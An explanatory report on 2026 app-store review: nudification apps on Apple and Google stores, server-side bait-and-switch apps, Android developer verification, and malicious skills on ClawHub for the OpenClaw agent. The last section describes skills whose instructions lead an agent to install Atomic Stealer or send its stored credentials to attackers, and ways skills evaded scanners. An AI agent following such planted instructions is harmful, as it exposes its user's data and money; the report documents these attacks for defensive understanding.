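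"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, usually without that person's consent. Apple's rules already prohibited pornography when these apps appeared. The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, searched the App Store and Google Play for these apps three times in 2026. It tested them with AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

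| Report | How the group searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Searches for terms such as "nudify", plus a list of apps from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 apps on the App Store and 55 on Google Play, with 38 on both |
| April 2026 | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 of 46 apps on the App Store and 20 of 49 on Google Play |
| October 2026 | Top 15 results for 14 search terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 apps across the two stores |

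These totals don't show a trend, because the group searched differently each time. It also counted some apps that produced only partial nudity or bikini pictures. The April figure of about 40% applies to searches for words like "undress" and "deepnude", not to the App Store as a whole. But the reports do show that such apps were easy to find months after Apple first learned of the problem.

Apple said it had removed 28 apps after Tech Transparency Project published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, though the group counted 27. Apple removed another 15 after the group published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April. The group also found in April that an advertisement for a nudification app was the top result in three of its App Store searches. Apple sells and places those advertisements itself, so it had another opportunity to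 notice the apps being advertised.

By the autumn, Apple was blocking searches for "nudify", "undress" and three similar terms. Tech Transparency Project still found such apps under innocent descriptions such as "AI photo editor" and "AI try on", as it reports in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). Parental controls didn't keep them off the boy's accounts. Apple and Google both set age ratings based on what developers say about their apps, so a developer who gives a false answer can also get past parental controls.

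The October report puts the apps' combined downloads at 5.5 billion and their revenue at $3.9 billion. Many of the apps were general photo and video editors, and the figures cover all uses, so they greatly overstate how much people used the apps to digitally undress anyone.

Many of these apps seem to have been ordinary editing tools with poor filters. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports on a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body. The researchers could make nonconsensual nude images with 109 of them, and another 16 blocked only some attempts. The other 30 evidently blocked every attempt, so an app can offer face swapping and still prevent this use.

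A reviewer could run the same test in a few minutes with a picture of a fictional person. Apple could require it for every app that edits photos of people, without needing access to the developer's server. Nobody outside Apple knows whether its reviewers already run this test, or how many of the apps would have failed it when Apple approved them. But some developers claimed not to know what their own apps could do, which suggests that nobody had tested them properly.

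### How an approved app changes without new code

Researchers showed in 2013 that an app could behave differently after Apple approved it. An AI photo editor can do this without a trick. The app typically sends the picture and the user's request to a server, where an AI model makes the new image, and the phone only displays the result. If the developer replaces the model or relaxes its filter, the app can produce images it blocked the day before. The code on the phone hasn't changed, so its signature remains valid and Apple has no update to review.

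The server may also belong to someone other than the developer. One app in the Tech Transparency Project's April report made its images with Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The group got the app to produce a partly nude picture. The app's developer, Masaki Matsushita, said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and then tightened the moderation settings. If the supplier changes the model, such an app could behave differently without the developer doing anything.

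Apple requires developers to keep their servers running during review so that reviewers can try the whole app. Reviewers see only how the server behaves for them that day, and a dishonest developer can make it behave differently for other people.

A WIRED investigation published in November 2026 described a large network of apps that worked this way, presented as language tutors, workout coaches or tools for making pet portraits. Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit research group AI Forensics examined their code. When somebody installed one of the apps, it sent a server information including the user's language and where the user had come from. The server's response determined whether the app showed the innocent version or a web page for making sexual images. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Bouchaud as saying that one trigger appeared to be arriving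 through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. Someone who found the same app in the store would probably see only the harmless version, and presumably a reviewer would too.

AI Forensics linked 444 apps to the network. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that 21 of them were still on the App Store and 27 on Google Play on 11 September 2026, so at most about a tenth were still available in either store. WIRED found that Google had already removed most of the ones it carried. The network nevertheless lasted for about a year because it kept adding apps, at times dozens in a week. Removals apparently came quickly enough to inconvenience the operators, but were too slow or cost them too little to stop them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the apps were traced to Chinese developers and a company in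 Hong Kong.

Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had replaced the web content afterwards. It removed 19 apps after WIRED supplied the web addresses they used. Apps that look unrelated may contact the same servers, so when Apple finds one bad app, it can search the store for others that use the same addresses. Operators can change addresses, but they would then have to keep separate servers for their apps, which costs more than copying an app under a new name.

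Apple could also install a sample of apps by following their advertisements. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 that fitted the network's pattern, so Apple would have many to choose from. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets connected to the network and had stopped 209 apps from advertising. If advertisements brought the operators most of their users, this may have hurt them more than losing a few apps.

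Removing an app from the store doesn't necessarily stop it from working. The Tech Transparency Project found that nudification apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores. Existing users can continue to make images as long as the developer keeps the server running. The company that hosts the server or supplies the AI model could cut off the app for everyone, but Apple doesn't control the server or the model.

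### San Francisco's demand

On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps, eight of them on the App Store. Most of the 13 were advertised as face-swapping tools. According to TechSpot, the city's letters argued that the companies were "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography, because they carried the apps in their stores, handled the payments and kept a share.

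The argument about payments avoids some of the difficulties of review. Apple may be unable to predict what an app's server will do next month, but it knows which developers it is paying. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports the letters' claim that both companies had been on notice about these payments for almost a year. California allows victims to sue third parties that help produce such images. The letters warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to contact the city.

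Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. It had also acted after outsiders identified particular apps in January and April. 404 Media described an earlier case in which Apple removed three apps only after the site's reporters sent the company links. Outside complaints have clearly been an important part of enforcement, but 404 Media's conclusion that Apple couldn't find such apps by itself is a little too strong, since nobody outside the company can see the ones it finds and removes without publicity.

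The Tech Transparency Project points out that Apple and Google profit from the apps they fail to remove. The apps in its January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so the two companies together would have received at most about $35 million. That is a tiny sum for either company and seems unlikely to have persuaded them to tolerate apps that do so much harm to their reputations. The cost of repeatedly checking hundreds of thousands of apps is a more plausible reason for the slow response.

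### The rule changes of October 2026

Apple announced changes to its guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October report. Apple presented the changes as strengthening existing rules, but Rijo found that the announcement didn't quite match the guidelines themselves.

The largest difference is in Guideline 1.2, on user-generated content. Apple says in the announcement that the guideline now explicitly covers nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, "as content that apps must proactively prevent and remove". The guideline itself lists such imagery at the start, among the "particular challenges" that these apps present. The requirements that follow, such as filters and a way to report offensive content, are much the same as before.

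The penalty is also softer in the guideline than in the announcement. According to the announcement, developers who lack adequate safeguards, or don't fix violations after a warning, risk removal from the App Store. Under the guideline, Apple first asks such developers to fix the problem, and then "may" consider them in breach of its code of conduct. This gives a careless developer a reasonable chance to repair a filter, but a developer who intended the app to make these images could restrict it temporarily and loosen it again later.

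The guideline makes one useful addition: it now names "AI content creation apps" among the apps it covers. The previous text referred to "user-generated content", which the maker of a photo editor could have argued meant social networks. However, the requirement to filter material before posting still fits a social network best. A nudification app can deliver the image directly to the person who asked for it, who may then share it elsewhere. The important safeguard is for the app to refuse to make the image, and a clearer rule would have required that directly.

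The other main change is a new guideline, 2.5.19, against bait-and-switch apps. Apple's announcement gives nudification as an example. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that the developer can lose both the app and membership of Apple's developer programme. Apps have also turned into gambling sites after Apple approved them, as すまほん!! describes in *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026).

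Apple already had rules against all of this. In guideline 2.3.1, it banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and warned that repeat or serious offenders would be removed from the developer programme. In the introduction to the guidelines, it said it would expel anyone who tried to trick the review process. A rule about subscriptions already used the term "bait-and-switch". The new guideline gives the offence its own number, which may help Apple explain a ban or defend one in court, but it doesn't give reviewers a new way to find the apps.

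Apple made a third change to the introduction to its legal rules. The earlier text said that Apple would notify the authorities about apps that facilitated human trafficking or the exploitation of children. Now Apple will also remove such apps and block them from other stores. According to *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026), Apple's shorter announcement left out other edits made the same day, including a ban on sale prices in promotional images.

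Tsai was unimpressed by Apple's decision to strengthen rules that already prohibited the apps. Tsai thinks App Review can't prevent bait-and-switch apps and can only punish the deception afterwards. This is mostly right for an app whose server shows reviewers a false version, but Apple deserves more blame than this view implies for the face-swapping apps that would have failed a simple test.

If Apple relies more on punishment, it matters whether it punishes the right people. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, has criticised how Apple now closes developer accounts. He wrote many of the guidelines and kept them deliberately vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't exploit precise wording. But he thinks vague rules are fair only if reviewers tell developers what they did wrong. In one recent case, Apple sent the developer of an AI photo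 app a letter alleging manipulative or misleading behaviour, without naming an app, version or date.

Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to decide these cases, and closed accounts only for real fraud such as fake reviews or stolen payments. Since about the middle of 2026, App Review itself seems to have been closing accounts, with no sign that anyone else checks the evidence. An organised network may expect to lose accounts and keep others ready, whereas an honest developer who loses one may lose every app they have made.

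## Android: malware inside and outside Google Play, and the 2026 identity rule

The effect of app review on malware is easier to judge on Android than on iPhones, because few iPhones run unreviewed apps. Most Android users install apps from Google Play, where Google reviews them, but they can also use another store or open a file from a website or chat. Google says far more malware comes from outside Play than from inside it. It used this finding to justify developer verification, which will eventually require most Android developers to prove their identity, wherever they distribute their apps.

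### What Google means by 50 times more malware

When Google announced the rule in August 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) reported "over 50 times more malware" from internet sideloading than from apps on Google Play. By March 2026, Google had raised the figure to more than 90 times. Google didn't explain what it had counted for either figure.

Google could have counted malicious files, installs of those files, or the proportion of installs that were malicious. These measures can differ widely, because criminals can turn one piece of malware into thousands of slightly different files. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) reports data from 12 million phones, in which a malware family called Necro had only 985 distinct files but reached about 680,000 phones. Another family, Hiddad, had about 130 times as many files (about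 128,000) but reached only a third as many phones (225,000).

Google also changed its wording. The first figure covered "internet-sideloaded sources", which Google uses to mean routes such as browsers and messaging apps. The second covered "sideloaded sources" in general. The increase could reflect a broader definition, better detection or a real rise in malware.

The figures probably draw on Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner for Android, which checks apps from every source. In 2025, Play Protect found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play, and Google kept 1.75 million apps from entering Play. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because the Play figure covers every kind of policy violation and counts apps that never reached users.

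Play Protect provides some check on sideloaded apps. It can block an app that comes from a browser or messaging app and requests permissions that fraudsters often abuse. According to Google, this protection blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 apps in 2025. Play Protect also prevents users from turning it off during a phone call, in case the caller is a scammer. If the 50-times figure includes malware that Play Protect blocked, it overstates the difference in how much malware ends up on people's devices.

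### Which routes delivered unwanted apps

Kotzias and colleagues offer a clearer comparison because they explain what they counted. Two of the three worked for NortonLifeLock, an antivirus company, and they used records from its customers' phones between June and September 2019. The records usually show what installed each app, so the researchers could tell whether it came from Play, another store or somewhere else. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, so the term covers nuisances such as aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

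By this measure, 18.3% of the phones encountered an unwanted app in those four months, and 11.2% encountered malware. The researchers noted that this was no better than earlier results for Windows computers in large companies, despite Android's sandbox and official store.

| Route | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct files | Risk per install (Play = 1) |
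|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Restoring a backup | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Opening a file manually | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 19 |
| Phone maker's or carrier's own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19 |
| Browser | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Too few to calculate |

The first four columns come from Kotzias and colleagues. For the last column, I divided each route's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs and compared the result with Play's.

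Opening a file manually is closest to what most people mean by sideloading. Files installed this way were four times as likely to be unwanted as files from Play, but installs were about 19 times as likely to be of unwanted files, presumably because people installed those files more often. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether you count files or installs. Both figures are well below Google's 50 or 90 times, but they don't disprove its claim, since they are from 2019 and include adware.

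The software that phone makers and carriers put on phones was just as risky per install. Some of it installs further apps, apparently because advertisers pay for this. An identity check would do little about such installs, because the phone's maker is already known.

The researchers could use VirusTotal to check only about 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so they probably undercounted unwanted apps. Their sample included many phones from the United States, India and Japan, but only several thousand from Indonesia, one of the first countries where Google introduced its identity rule.

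The share of unwanted files varied widely among other stores. It was about 0.7% for files from Amazon's store, close to Play's 0.6%, and 0.9% for the phone maker Vivo's, but 10.5% for Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% for Huawei's. A store can therefore be fairly safe without belonging to Google, though being run by a large company doesn't guarantee it.

Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted installs but still delivered two thirds of them. To see how this can happen, suppose people install 900 apps from a reviewed store, where 1% are harmful, and 100 from elsewhere, where 5% are harmful. The store delivers nine harmful apps and the other sources deliver five. An install from the store is one fifth as likely to be harmful, but the store accounts for 64% of the harmful installs because people install nine times as many apps from it.

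If a new rule stopped every harmful app outside the store, it would prevent five of the 14 and leave nine. Halving the rate inside the store would prevent four or five, nearly as many. So even a large difference in risk between the routes doesn't show that the riskier one deserves most of the attention.

### Why people who sideload differ from those who don't

A manual install was about 19 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, but this doesn't mean that review makes apps 19 times safer, because people who sideload are often looking for different things, such as free copies of paid games or tools that Play forbids. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that some knowingly install unwanted apps for what they do. Others install a file because a scammer tells them to over the phone. In China, where people have limited access to Play, using another store is normal.

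*One Size Does not Fit All* (2023) used installation records from 12 million devices to examine how the risk of encountering malicious apps differs between kinds of user. Comparing malware rates inside and outside Play without accounting for these differences overstates the effect of app review, because people who use only Play tend to be more cautious. If everyone had to use Play, some people who now install apps from elsewhere would look for similarly risky apps in Play.

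*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compares sideloaded parental-control apps with those on Play by the permissions they request, how they handle encryption and whether they match known signs of stalkerware, which is software for secretly monitoring somebody else's phone. Comparing apps that serve the same purpose helps separate the effect of Google's review from the choices of developers, but it can't do so fully, because developers who expect Google to reject an app may never submit it.

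Review can also move harmful apps elsewhere. Google Play first cracked down on stalkerware more than a decade ago, and the trade then moved off Play, according to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024). This widened the gap between Play and other sources by making Play safer and the others worse, but it may not have protected many victims.

Still, review probably prevents a good deal of harm, partly because people are slow to remove bad apps. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) followed 11.7 million customers of a mobile security product in 2019 and 2020. Harmful apps stayed on their phones for an average of 24 days after the product detected them. Android doesn't let such products delete other apps automatically, so they can only warn the user.

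### How developer verification works

Android has long required developers to sign their apps, but the signature usually doesn't establish who the developer is, because most developers create their own certificate and no outside authority checks the name on it. The signature lets a phone confirm that an update comes from whoever holds the key that signed the original app. Developer verification links that key to a person or organisation that Google has identified.

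A developer who distributes only outside Play starts by opening an account in Google's new Android Developer Console. A full account costs $25 and requires government identification. An organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take up to 28 days to obtain, according to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*.

The developer then registers each app by giving Google the app's package name, a unique identifier such as com.example.budget, and evidence that they hold the key that signs it. Google says this takes less than ten minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Developers on Play had less to do, because Google had already verified most of them and automatically registered more than 99% of their apps. Google warned that it would remove any unregistered apps from Play worldwide after 30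 September 2026. Companies that distribute apps to their own staff through a managed store are exempt.

On the phone, a system service, Android Developer Verifier, checks whether the app belongs to a verified developer. If it does, the user installs the app as before. The rule applies to certified devices (those Google has approved to run Google's apps) with Android 7 or later.

Registration should also make some fakes harder to install. Outside Play, a criminal can give a fake app the same package name as a popular one. Kotzias and colleagues found 1.83 million phones with apps signed using publicly available test keys, and some of these apps had the package names of Minecraft and WhatsApp. Once the real developer has registered a name and key, a fake with the same name but a different key should fail the check. However, a criminal can still copy the icon and choose a new package name.

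Google offers three ways to avoid full verification. The first is a free limited distribution account for students, teachers and hobbyists, which launched in August 2026 and requires only an email address. Google has since raised the account's cap from 20 devices to 50.

People with some technical skill can instead use Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool developers use to control a phone from a computer. It can install unregistered apps without a waiting period (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

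Everyone else can use the advanced flow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists its steps. The user first turns on a setting in the phone's developer options. They then authenticate, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. Finally, they return to the setting and allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

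| Route | What the maker provides | What the user does | Who can install the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | $25 and government ID | Installs normally | Anyone |
| Limited account | Email address | Uses an authorised device | Up to 50 devices |
| adb | Nothing | Connects the phone to a computer | People who can use the tool |
| Advanced flow | Nothing | Changes a setting and waits 24 hours | Anyone who completes the steps |

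The 24-hour wait makes sense as a defence against phone scams. A scammer who pretends to call from the victim's bank relies on urgency, and the wait gives the victim time to hang up and ring the bank. The restart probably helps too, since it should end the call.

The delay is much less useful against stalkerware. A stalker usually has physical access to the phone, and one who lives with the victim and knows their PIN can turn on the setting one evening and install the app the next. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* describes a more suitable design, Google's Advanced Protection, which is an optional mode that blocks sideloading except through adb. Turning it off requires the owner's Google password and triggers notifications that could alert the victim.

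### What happened after 30 September 2026

Google first planned to apply the rule to every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from 30 September 2026. It later limited this phase to installs from seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google added a clarification to its March announcement only the day before the rule took effect. The stores recognise each other's verification, so developers need to verify only once, according to TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification*.

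This phase therefore left out the browser and messaging-app downloads that Google had used to justify the rule. It also covered several stores that already had fairly low rates of unwanted apps. In the 2019 data, the rate was 0.9% for Vivo, 1.1% for Xiaomi and 1.2% for Samsung, although it was 2.8% for Oppo. Even if the rule works well, its first phase was unlikely to reduce malware much.

In November, Google announced in *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027* that the global rollout would start in January. Pogorelec and Simons both report Google's figure that registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installs, but neither reports any change in malware or fraud. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), summed up the first weeks as "Apparently, nothing exploded". This suggests that the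 rule caused no widespread disruption, but doesn't show that it protected anyone.

Coverage is less complete than the 99% figure suggests, because most installs come from Play. If Play still accounts for 87% of installs, as it did in 2019, 13% come from elsewhere. Unregistered apps could then make up just under 1% of all installs but about 8% of those from outside Play. Malware is probably much more common among these unregistered installs than among the other 99%.

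Google could learn more from the next phase, when it plans to extend the rule to more installation sources over several months. It could compare fraud rates in countries where the rule covers sideloaded files with rates in similar countries where it doesn't yet. It would need to choose the countries carefully, because it started with places where fraudulent apps were a particular problem, and an unusually high fraud rate may fall even without a new rule.

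### What identity adds when AI makes apps cheap

Frey compares verification to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Most of its benefit therefore has to come from making it harder for banned developers to return.

AI could make this benefit more important. Suppose a criminal uses AI to produce 100 different versions of a fake banking app at almost no cost. Without verification, Google has to find each version separately. If developers must verify their identity and the criminal registers all 100 versions under one identity, Google can block the other 99 once it catches one. To prevent this, the criminal would need 100 identities, which would probably cost far more than the apps.

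Kotzias and colleagues found that iMobLife, a maker of phone-cleaning and mindfulness apps, used at least six Play developer accounts under different names. If Google removed the apps in one account, those in the others could remain available. Identity verification makes this harder only if Google can recognise when several identities belong to the same group. Criminals can also buy or steal identities, as they have done to sign Windows malware.

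Google Play offers weak evidence that verification deters bad developers. Google introduced the requirement there in 2023 and banned 333,000 developer accounts that year. The number fell to 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. You would expect roughly this decline if bad developers found it harder to open new accounts. But Google also added other checks during those years, and it may have banned fewer accounts because it caught fewer offenders. The number of apps it blocked fell much less, from 2.28 million to 1.75 million.

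Malware still gets onto Play through developers who have passed verification. The photo-stealing malware SparkCat was on Play in 2025, two years after verification began. Developers can also bring malware in unknowingly, as they did with XcodeGhost on the iPhone. Necro reached Play inside CamScanner, a popular document-scanning app, whose developers said the malware came from a third-party advertising component.

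The limited accounts may attract criminals too. Reaching 10,000 phones would have taken 500 accounts under the original cap of 20 devices, but takes only 200 under the new cap of 50. Google can watch for people who open accounts in bulk, and having to authorise each device should slow a scam. But an email address is a very weak form of identity, and every increase in the cap makes abuse easier.

AI app builders also have to decide whose identity each app carries, as they do on Windows. Older online app generators, which let people make simple apps without programming, often signed every customer's app with one certificate. In the 2019 data, about 20% of the files signed with SeattleCloud's certificate were unwanted, as were 28% of those signed with AppsGeyser's and 60% of those signed with WordPress2Apk's. Kotzias and colleagues thought these companies might have done little to vet what their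 customers published.

A separate account for each customer looks more practical on Android than a separate certificate does on Windows, because Google's new APIs let other platforms register apps on a developer's behalf. The builder could still handle most of the work, and Google could ban one customer without affecting the rest.

### The critics' objections

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, provide government ID and list their apps' identifiers. It argues that people bought Android phones on the understanding that they could run any software they chose. In its view, developers shouldn't need Google's approval to give an app to friends and family.

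Google replies that sideloading is "not going anywhere". It says the $25 fee covers administrative costs, and points to the free limited accounts for hobbyists and to adb and the advanced flow for experienced users. These are substantial concessions, and the campaign exaggerates when it says the change "irrevocably blocks" people from running software of their choice. But Google controls the exceptions. It has already made the limited accounts more generous, and could later make them or the advanced flow stricter.

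F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source Android apps, warned in 2025 that the rule would end the project in its current form, because it can't force developers to register with Google and doesn't want to claim their package names for itself. F-Droid often builds apps from the published source code and signs them with its own key, so an app's signer may not be its developer.

Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues and allows an app store to register apps for developers who give permission. This helps authors who are willing to cooperate, but not apps whose authors have lost interest or object to dealing with Google, even if those apps are safe and widely used. F-Droid's users are probably better able than most to complete the advanced flow, but the 24-hour wait will make it hard to attract new users.

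Some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who make tools for avoiding censorship. Google says it will handle government requests for information through the same legal process as before. But it will now hold the names of developers who previously didn't have to give them, so a government that makes a valid request could learn more.

A central register also gives Google, and any government that can pressure it, a way to restrict a developer across many sources at once. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia is preparing for a possible restriction that Google has not announced*, reports concern in Moscow that verification could make Russian apps harder to install. Google hasn't said it will restrict them. But Russian developers who lose access to Play can currently use other sources, which will become much less convenient if Google also refuses to register them.

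Android enthusiasts largely dislike the advanced flow. In an Android Authority poll that Keverenge cites, 82% of respondents said it was overkill or made Android less open. Readers of a site about Android are much more likely than most people to sideload safely, so the poll is weak evidence of what the people the delay is meant to protect think. Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan in statements that Google published. These organizations deal with fraud victims and don't bear much of the burden on hobbyists.

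### A hobbyist shares a budget app with ten friends

Suppose that in December 2026 someone in Brazil has an AI tool build the household budget app and wants ten friends to try it. The rule there still covers only the participating stores, so the hobbyist can send the file in a chat. Each friend opens it and gives the chat app permission to install software. Play Protect scans the file and may block it if the app asks for a sensitive permission, such as access to text messages to record purchases from the bank's alerts.

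Once the rule covers files like this one, the hobbyist's easiest option will be a limited account. The hobbyist signs up with an email address, registers the app and authorises ten devices out of a maximum of 50. If a friend forwards the file to a colleague whose phone isn't authorised, the colleague can't install it in the normal way. The main difficulty may be finding out about the account, since someone who has never programmed may hear of registration only when the app won't install on a friend's phone. The AI tool could prevent this by explaining the requirement when it creates the file.

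If the hobbyist doesn't register, all ten friends can go through the advanced flow and wait a day. The setting applies to other unverified apps too, so a friend who chooses the indefinite option will be easier to trick into installing malware later. Choosing the seven-day option limits that risk. The hobbyist could avoid the wait by connecting each friend's phone to a computer and using adb, but few people would do this ten times for a budget app.

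The friends already know who made the app, so they would learn nothing from verification. Registration and Play Protect, which looks for malicious behaviour on the phone, probably wouldn't reveal an insecure online database. The hobbyist could also avoid all these steps by sharing the app as a web page.

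## Lightly checked stores for AI agent add-ons and code packages

ClawHub, a store for add-ons to an AI agent called OpenClaw, opened with almost none of the checks that Apple and Google apply to apps. Researchers soon found hundreds of malicious add-ons there. This seems to support app review, though the lack of review may not be the main reason for the problem. ClawHub was also new and growing very fast, and its add-ons could reach almost everything on a user's computer.

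### What a skill is and who could publish one

OpenClaw runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks there. People connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps, and add abilities by installing skills. A skill is a small bundle of files built around a document called SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary language how to do a task. A budgeting skill might explain how to download bank statements each month and sort the spending.

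*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them. The agent may then read files, run commands or send messages. Only about a tenth of the skills on ClawHub at the end of May 2026 included any code files, and in most of the others the written instructions were in effect the program.

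According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), documentation dated 2 February, anyone could publish a skill with an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The documentation doesn't mention any scanning. ClawHub relied on users to report bad skills, and automatically hid a skill once more than three people had reported it. Moderators could then delete the skill and ban its publisher, who could come back with another week-old account.

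### Hundreds of malicious skills in the first weeks

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, or about 12%, were malicious. All but six of these seemed to come from a single campaign. Koi sells protection against this kind of malware, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check them.

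The attackers named their skills to look like cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers or automatic updaters, and some names were misspellings of "ClawHub". The professional-looking instructions required users to install another program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't easily scan. Mac users got a command to paste into the Terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer. Apple had mistakenly notarized Atomic Stealer in other cases, but this time the attackers didn't need Apple's approval because their script removed the quarantine label that triggers Gatekeeper's check.

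Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. One, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's own stored credentials to the attacker.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found the fake prerequisite in 607 of them. It concludes that most of this was ordinary package malware adapted to skills.

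Other researchers got quite different totals. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the Chinese security company Antiy, which traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only skills that its researchers confirmed by hand to be malicious, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

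| Who counted | Date | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 |
| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184 | Not stated |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 2026 | 76 | An earlier copy of the whole store |

Some of the confusion comes from attackers republishing the same skill under new names and accounts. None of these figures measures how many people lost anything, and download counts don't help much because the attackers inflated them to make their skills rank higher.

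### The checks ClawHub added

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in early February (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). Besides the usual antivirus check, an AI model reads the whole skill and summarises what it does. OpenClaw said it would approve skills that this analysis classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan every skill daily.

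The daily scans matter because a publisher can change a skill after people start to trust it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

OpenClaw admitted that the scans had a large gap, because a skill can harm its user through plain-language instructions that don't match any virus signature. ClawHub therefore added its own system, ClawScan, in which an AI agent looks for this kind of risk. In June 2026, OpenClaw described a stricter process that checks every skill before publication. ClawScan rates each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious based on its origin, its moderation history and the results from three scanners. One of these, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions.

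ClawHub has also tightened its account rules. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers, who can be automatically warned and then banned. But anyone with an old enough GitHub account can still publish, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. ClawHub has never adopted an identity check like Google's.

Removing a skill also doesn't necessarily clean the computers of people who installed it. Some of the early skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was removed.

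### Whether the checks helped

On 31 May 2026, ClawHub's own system classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious. That is 0.3%, compared with the 12% that Koi found in February.

The real improvement is probably smaller than this suggests. Koi had a researcher validate its findings, while ClawHub's verdicts came from an AI model. ClawHub also removes malicious skills, so a snapshot of the store leaves out many it had already caught. Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, warn against using their data to estimate how common malicious skills are. It would be a better test if Koi repeated its February audit with the same methods.

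Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. That is few for such a large store, but two of the cases are embarrassing. One skill used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the February campaign, and it still passed ClawHub's audit. In the other, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, making it too large for many scanners to process. Another security company had publicly identified that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

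Two of the others contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to promote a token, a scheme designed to profit the operator. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

The scanners' results also show why ClawHub can't block everything that looks risky. At least one of the three scanners flagged 53% of all skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. SkillSpector flagged almost half the store, mainly because useful skills often need a lot of access. VirusTotal was more selective and flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, but those 150 made up only about 3% of the skills it flagged. Fifty of the 206 weren't flagged by any of the three scanners.

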